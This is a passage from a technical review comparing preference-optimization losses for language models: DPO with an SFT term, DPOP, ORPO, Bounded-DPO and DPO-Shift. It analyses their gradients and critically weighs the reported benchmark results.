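The rejected gradient keeps its weight of βσ(−m), while the chosen gradient's weight becomes βσ(−m) + α. As the margin m grows, βσ(−m) shrinks but α stays fixed, so the rejected gradient's weight falls relative to the chosen gradient's, and the loss gradually turns into plain SFT.

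Liu, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Provably Mitigating Overoptimization in RLHF*, derive this loss from a worst-case argument. Preference data say little about responses unlike those in the dataset, so many reward models fit the labels about equally well. Their method looks for the language model that does best against the least favourable of these reward models:

max over π, min over r: η · E[ r(x, y) − r(x, y⁰) − β · KL(π‖π_ref) ] + L_pref(r)

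Here y comes from the model π, y⁰ comes from a baseline distribution, L_pref measures how badly the reward model r fits the labels, and η sets how pessimistic the method is. Under some regularity conditions, the maximum and the minimum can be swapped. The inner maximum then has the known solution from RLHF, with reward β log(π/π_ref) + β log Z. When this reward is substituted, the log Z terms cancel, L_pref becomes the DPO loss, and the first part becomes −ηβ log π(y⁰ | x) plus a constant. If the baseline is the distribution of chosen responses, this term is the SFT loss with weight ηβ.

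Liu and colleagues prove that the resulting model's shortfall against any competitor whose responses the data cover well shrinks as 1/√N, where N is the number of pairs. The proof sets both η and β proportional to 1/√N, so the recommended weight of the SFT term shrinks as 1/N, as more data reduces the need for caution.

Their example has three responses with true rewards of 1, 0.5 and 0, and a single pair that prefers the first to the second. The DPO loss is lowest when the second response has zero probability, no matter how the rest is divided between the first and third. With the SFT term added, the loss is lowest when the first response has all the probability. Changing beta could not have the same effect, because beta changes only the size of a pair's gradient, while the SFT term changes its direction.

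Liu and colleagues followed the Zephyr recipe for two models of about 7 billion parameters and compared DPO with and without the term.

| Measure | Mistral-based: DPO | With SFT term | Gemma-based: DPO | With SFT term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench, out of 10 | 7.28 | 7.38 | 7.69 | 7.92 |
| AlpacaEval 2, length-corrected | 21.2 | 23.3 | 15.4 | 15.5 |
| Head-to-head wins, GPT-4 as judge | 44% | 56% | 46% | 54% |

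Adding the extra term to DPO kept chosen responses notably more likely. The differences in quality all favour the term too, but they are small, and each head-to-head result comes from 150 comparisons, too few to distinguish a 56 percent win rate from a tie. The main comparison does not include SFT on the chosen responses alone, so it measures only what the term adds to DPO.

The effect of the SFT term depends on its coefficient and on whether it is divided by response length, so two recipes with the same coefficient can be close to SFT or close to DPO. Liu and colleagues selected η = 0.005, which by their formula puts the relative push at 0.99 when training starts. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (Meta, 2024) gives a coefficient of 0.2 with beta at 0.1. If the SFT term is the full log-probability of the response, the relative push starts at 0.2. With the length division that Pang and colleagues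 used, it would start at about 0.99 for a response of 284 tokens, the average in Llama 3's preference data.

Meta's developers added the SFT term to keep the desired formatting and to prevent a fall in the log-probability of chosen responses. They removed formatting tokens, such as the marker that ends a reply, from the DPO loss because they had seen models repeat text at the end of a reply or stop abruptly. These tokens occur in both responses, so DPO raises and lowers their probability at once. The developers also discarded pairs that annotators considered close in quality. These measures limit the harm that similar pairs can do, as filtering by CHES score does, but the description of the recipe includes no measurement of the SFT term's effect on its own.

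*Atla Selene Mini* (2025), which describes a Llama 3.1 8B model trained to judge other models' answers, also uses the SFT term. The search over its coefficient tried 0.5 and 1 but not 0, so the use of the term is not evidence that it helped.

### A floor under the chosen response

DPO-Positive (DPOP), which Pal and colleagues proposed in *Smaug* (2024), acts only when the chosen response falls below its reference probability. With r⁺ and r⁻ for the two implicit rewards, its loss is

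−log σ( r⁺ − r⁻ − λ · max(0, −r⁺) )

When the chosen response's likelihood is above its level under the reference model, the penalty is zero and the gradient is the same as DPO's. Below that level, the chosen response's gradient has 1 + λ times the weight of the rejected response's. With λ = 5, the value from the original work, the rejected response's weight relative to the chosen one's drops from 1 to 1/6.

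In the example at the start of this section, DPO lowers the chosen response's probability and a relative push of 1/6 raises it. DPOP would therefore alternate between the two and hold the chosen response near its reference probability. *Rethinking DPO* observed something like this in a small test network with four prompts and four possible responses to each. DPOP kept the chosen responses from losing probability but barely raised one of them, while the rejected responses fell to zero and some responses outside the pairs gained. A floor keeps the chosen response from being displaced, but it does not determine where the rejected response's probability goes.

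### SFT with an odds-ratio penalty

In *ORPO*, Hong, Lee and Thorne (2024) add a mild penalty on the rejected response to SFT. They began by fine-tuning OPT-350M, a small older model, on only the chosen responses in Anthropic's dialogues. The rejected responses also gained probability, as they did for Tajwar and colleagues, and sometimes became more likely than the chosen ones.

Odds ratio preference optimization (ORPO) trains in a single stage and, like CPO, needs no reference model. Let P(y) be the geometric mean of a response's token probabilities, and let odds(y) = P(y) / (1 − P(y)). The loss is

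L_ORPO = −log P(y⁺) − λ log σ( log [ odds(y⁺) / odds(y⁻) ] )

Write δ for the sigmoid of minus the log odds ratio, which shrinks as the model separates the two responses. The gradients of log P(y⁺) and log P(y⁻) then have the weights

a = 1 + λδ / (1 − P(y⁺))

b = λδ / (1 − P(y⁻))

For Mistral-7B, Hong and colleagues set λ to 0.1. If both values of P are 0.5 and the responses are equally long, the relative push is 0.09. It rises to 0.33 if both values are 0.9, because 1/(1 − P) grows as the model becomes more confident. The paper's explanation reverses this relationship. ORPO is thus much closer to SFT than to DPO, but it still separated chosen from rejected responses on Anthropic's dialogues when λ was 1. The chosen responses became about as likely as under SFT, and the rejected responses became less likely.

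The controlled comparison used three OPT models. Chosen-only SFT ran for one epoch, and DPO then started from the resulting models. A reward model trained on the same preference data scored the answers.

| Size | Anthropic dialogues: ORPO over SFT | ORPO over DPO | UltraFeedback: ORPO over SFT | ORPO over DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 125M | 84.0% | 41.7% | 73.2% | 48.8% |
| 350M | 82.7% | 49.4% | 80.5% | 50.5% |
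| 1.3B | 78.0% | 70.9% | 69.4% | 57.8% |

ORPO beat chosen-only SFT by a wide margin in every case, which supports the view that some contrast is valuable. Its results against DPO range from a loss to a clear win. Hong and colleagues note that ORPO did better against DPO as the models grew, but three sizes are weak evidence of a trend.

The comparisons with larger models are less reliable. On AlpacaEval, against answers from an older OpenAI model, Phi-2 won 48.4 percent of comparisons after SFT, 50.6 percent after SFT and DPO, and 71.8 percent after ORPO. For Llama-2-7B, neither SFT nor SFT followed by DPO produced answers that could be evaluated. Hong and colleagues see this as a sign that ORPO learns faster from limited data. It could equally mean that the baselines were badly tuned, since SFT on good answers normally produces at least readable text.

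### Bounding the rejected term

Bounded-DPO (BDPO), the method that *Rethinking DPO* proposes, replaces the rejected response's probability in the loss with a mixture:

π_mix(y⁻) = λ π_θ(y⁻) + (1 − λ) π_ref(y⁻)

This mixture can't fall below (1 − λ)π_ref(y⁻), so pushing the rejected response towards zero soon stops paying off. The relative push is

λ π_θ(y⁻) / π_mix(y⁻)

At the recommended λ of 0.5, the factor that scales the rejected response's gradient in BDPO is 0.5 at the start of training. It falls to 0.09 once the rejected response has a tenth of its reference probability, and to under 0.01 once its log-probability has fallen by 5, which is a very small change for a response of several hundred tokens. After that, BDPO is practically weighted SFT on the chosen response. The rejected response can contribute at most β log 2 to the margin, or 0.07 when β is 0.1, so the weight on a pair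 then depends almost entirely on the chosen response.

The bound also protects the chosen response. If the loss on a pair never rises above its starting value, then

π_θ(y⁺) / π_mix(y⁻) ≥ π_ref(y⁺) / π_ref(y⁻)

and, because π_mix(y⁻) is at least (1 − λ)π_ref(y⁻), the chosen response keeps at least a share 1 − λ of its reference probability. With λ = 0.5, its log-probability can fall by no more than 0.69. The guarantee concerns a single pair. In ordinary training the average loss can fall while the loss on some pairs rises.

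A stress test compared DPO, DPO with an SFT term, DPOP and BDPO by training Qwen2.5-0.5B for 100 epochs on one percent of UltraFeedback. DPO lowered the probability of both the chosen and the rejected responses, while the other three losses raised the probability of the chosen responses and lowered that of the rejected ones. The final KL divergence from the reference model was 372 for DPO, 347 for DPO with the SFT term, 240 for DPOP and 177 for BDPO. When asked to solve x² + 3 = 12, the DPO model repeated the equation endlessly, and the model trained with the SFT term wrote a long string of fractions. The latter model broke down even though its chosen responses had gained probability, likely because an SFT term with a fixed weight keeps training the model on the same few answers long after it has learned them.

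### The trade between chosen probability and margin

DPO-Shift, the method of Yang and colleagues, multiplies the rejected response's implicit reward by a number f between 0 and 1:

−log σ( r⁺ − f · r⁻ )

The relative push is simply f. Compared with DPO, and leaving out the common step size, one small step then changes the chosen log-probability by an extra

(1 − f) · ⟨g⁺, g⁻⟩

and the gap between the two log-probabilities by an extra

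(1 − f) · ( ⟨g⁺, g⁻⟩ − ‖g⁻‖² )

If the two gradients overlap, the first quantity is positive, so the chosen response's log-probability ends up higher than under DPO. The second is usually negative, so the gap grows less. It was negative for 81.7 percent of the UltraFeedback test pairs that Yang and colleagues measured on Llama 3-8B before preference training. Their averages imply that each unit of log-probability gained by the chosen response reduces the gap by roughly four units.

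The trade-off was milder in full training runs. With f at 0.99, the chosen responses in the test set were clearly more likely than after DPO, while the share of pairs that the model ordered correctly hardly changed. A one percent difference can matter because the gradients of different responses have a lot in common. DPO cancels most of this common part, but when f is 0.99, one percent of it survives and pushes in the same direction for pair after pair, so its effect can build up. This would also explain how the small SFT term of Liu and colleagues could have a visible effect.

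Raising f to 1.05 soon made Llama 3-8B produce unreadable text. The formulas suggest that a value above 1 could improve both quantities if the gradients pointed in opposing directions, but few pairs in current datasets are dissimilar enough for that.

Yang and colleagues trained two models on UltraFeedback at many values of f. GPT-4o graded the answers on MT-Bench:

| Training | Llama 3-8B | Qwen 2-7B |
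|---|---|---|
| Starting model, after SFT on other data | 5.64 | 5.88 |
| DPO-Shift, f = 0.5 | 6.12 | 6.15 |
| f = 0.6 | 6.17 | 6.33 |
| f = 0.7 | 6.50 | 6.58 |
| f = 0.8 | 6.73 | 6.87 |
| f = 0.9 | 6.74 | 6.73 |
| f = 0.95 | 6.44 | 6.88 |
| DPO (f = 1) | 6.51 | 6.88 |

This comes close to measuring how scores depend on the strength of the negative gradient. On both models, scores rise as f goes from 0.5 to 0.8 and then level off, so most of the push on rejected responses helps, but the last fifth adds little. However, a lower f also shortens the step when the gradients overlap. Yang and colleagues kept the learning rate fixed, so some of the drop in scores at low f could come from too little training.

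They also tried raising or lowering f during training, which is similar to the stage-aware weighting that Wang and colleagues tested, but simpler. Of all 16 settings, seven beat DPO on Llama and three beat it on Qwen. The best score on Qwen was 7.04, with f rising from 0.95 to 1. With so many settings compared against a single DPO run, the best one would probably score higher by chance alone.

### Several losses in one set-up

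*Rethinking DPO* compares most of these losses on the same data. Each run started with SFT on the chosen responses in the preference dataset and then moved to preference training. The IFEval scores in the table are averages of four accuracy measures. The GSM8K results come from models trained on a separate reasoning dataset.

| Training | IFEval, Qwen2.5-0.5B | IFEval, Qwen2.5-7B | GSM8K, Qwen2.5-0.5B |
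|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen-only SFT | 23.0 | – | – |
| DPO | 25.3 | 72.7 | 27.5 |
| DPO with SFT term | 26.0 | 73.5 | 26.9 |
| DPOP | 26.5 | 72.5 | 29.0 |
| ORPO | 25.8 | – | – |
| BDPO | 27.2 | 74.3 | 30.0 |

On the small model, every loss that uses rejected responses beat chosen-only SFT on IFEval by at least 2.2 points. The SFT model had no second training stage, so the other models' longer training may explain part of this lead. The order among the other losses is uncertain, partly because each setting had one run and the table reports the best combination of learning rate and number of epochs for each loss. IFEval has 541 prompts, so a prompt-level accuracy of 20 percent has a standard error of about 1.7 points. BDPO's lead over DPO is similar in size, although BDPO came first in all three columns of the table.

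### Whether likelier chosen responses mean better answers

Some results suggest that protecting the chosen response helps. The SFT term coincided with slightly better answers for Liu and colleagues and much better results in mathematics for Pang and colleagues. In Razin and colleagues' experiment, it kept the refusal rate from falling.

In other results, limiting the pull of rejected responses lowered scores. DPOP kept chosen responses likely in the stress test, but it scored slightly below DPO on the 7-billion-parameter model. The SFT term lowered the GSM8K score by half a point in the comparison above, although it had improved results on the same test for Pang and colleagues. DPO-Shift is the clearest example. Lowering f makes the chosen responses more likely, but at f = 0.5 both models score well below DPO.

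Yang and colleagues also report two measurements that overstate DPO-Shift's advantage. At f = 0.95, its perplexity on the chosen test responses was 4.5, compared with 19.0 for DPO. Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss per token, so the lower value only shows again that the chosen responses are more likely. Neither model beat DPO on MT-Bench at this setting. In the other test, a judge model preferred DPO-Shift's answers to DPO's when f was close to 1. But the judge's prompt included a reference answer from the dataset and instructions to reward closeness to it, which favours whichever model stays nearer the chosen responses.

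A more useful test would set λ in BDPO and f in DPO-Shift to zero, which reduces both losses to weighted SFT on the chosen responses. *Rethinking DPO* reports that BDPO beat DPO at every λ tested and did best at 0.5, while the lowest f in the DPO-Shift experiments was 0.5. Runs at zero, with a separate learning-rate search, would show how much of the gain over ordinary SFT remains when the rejected response has no influence.
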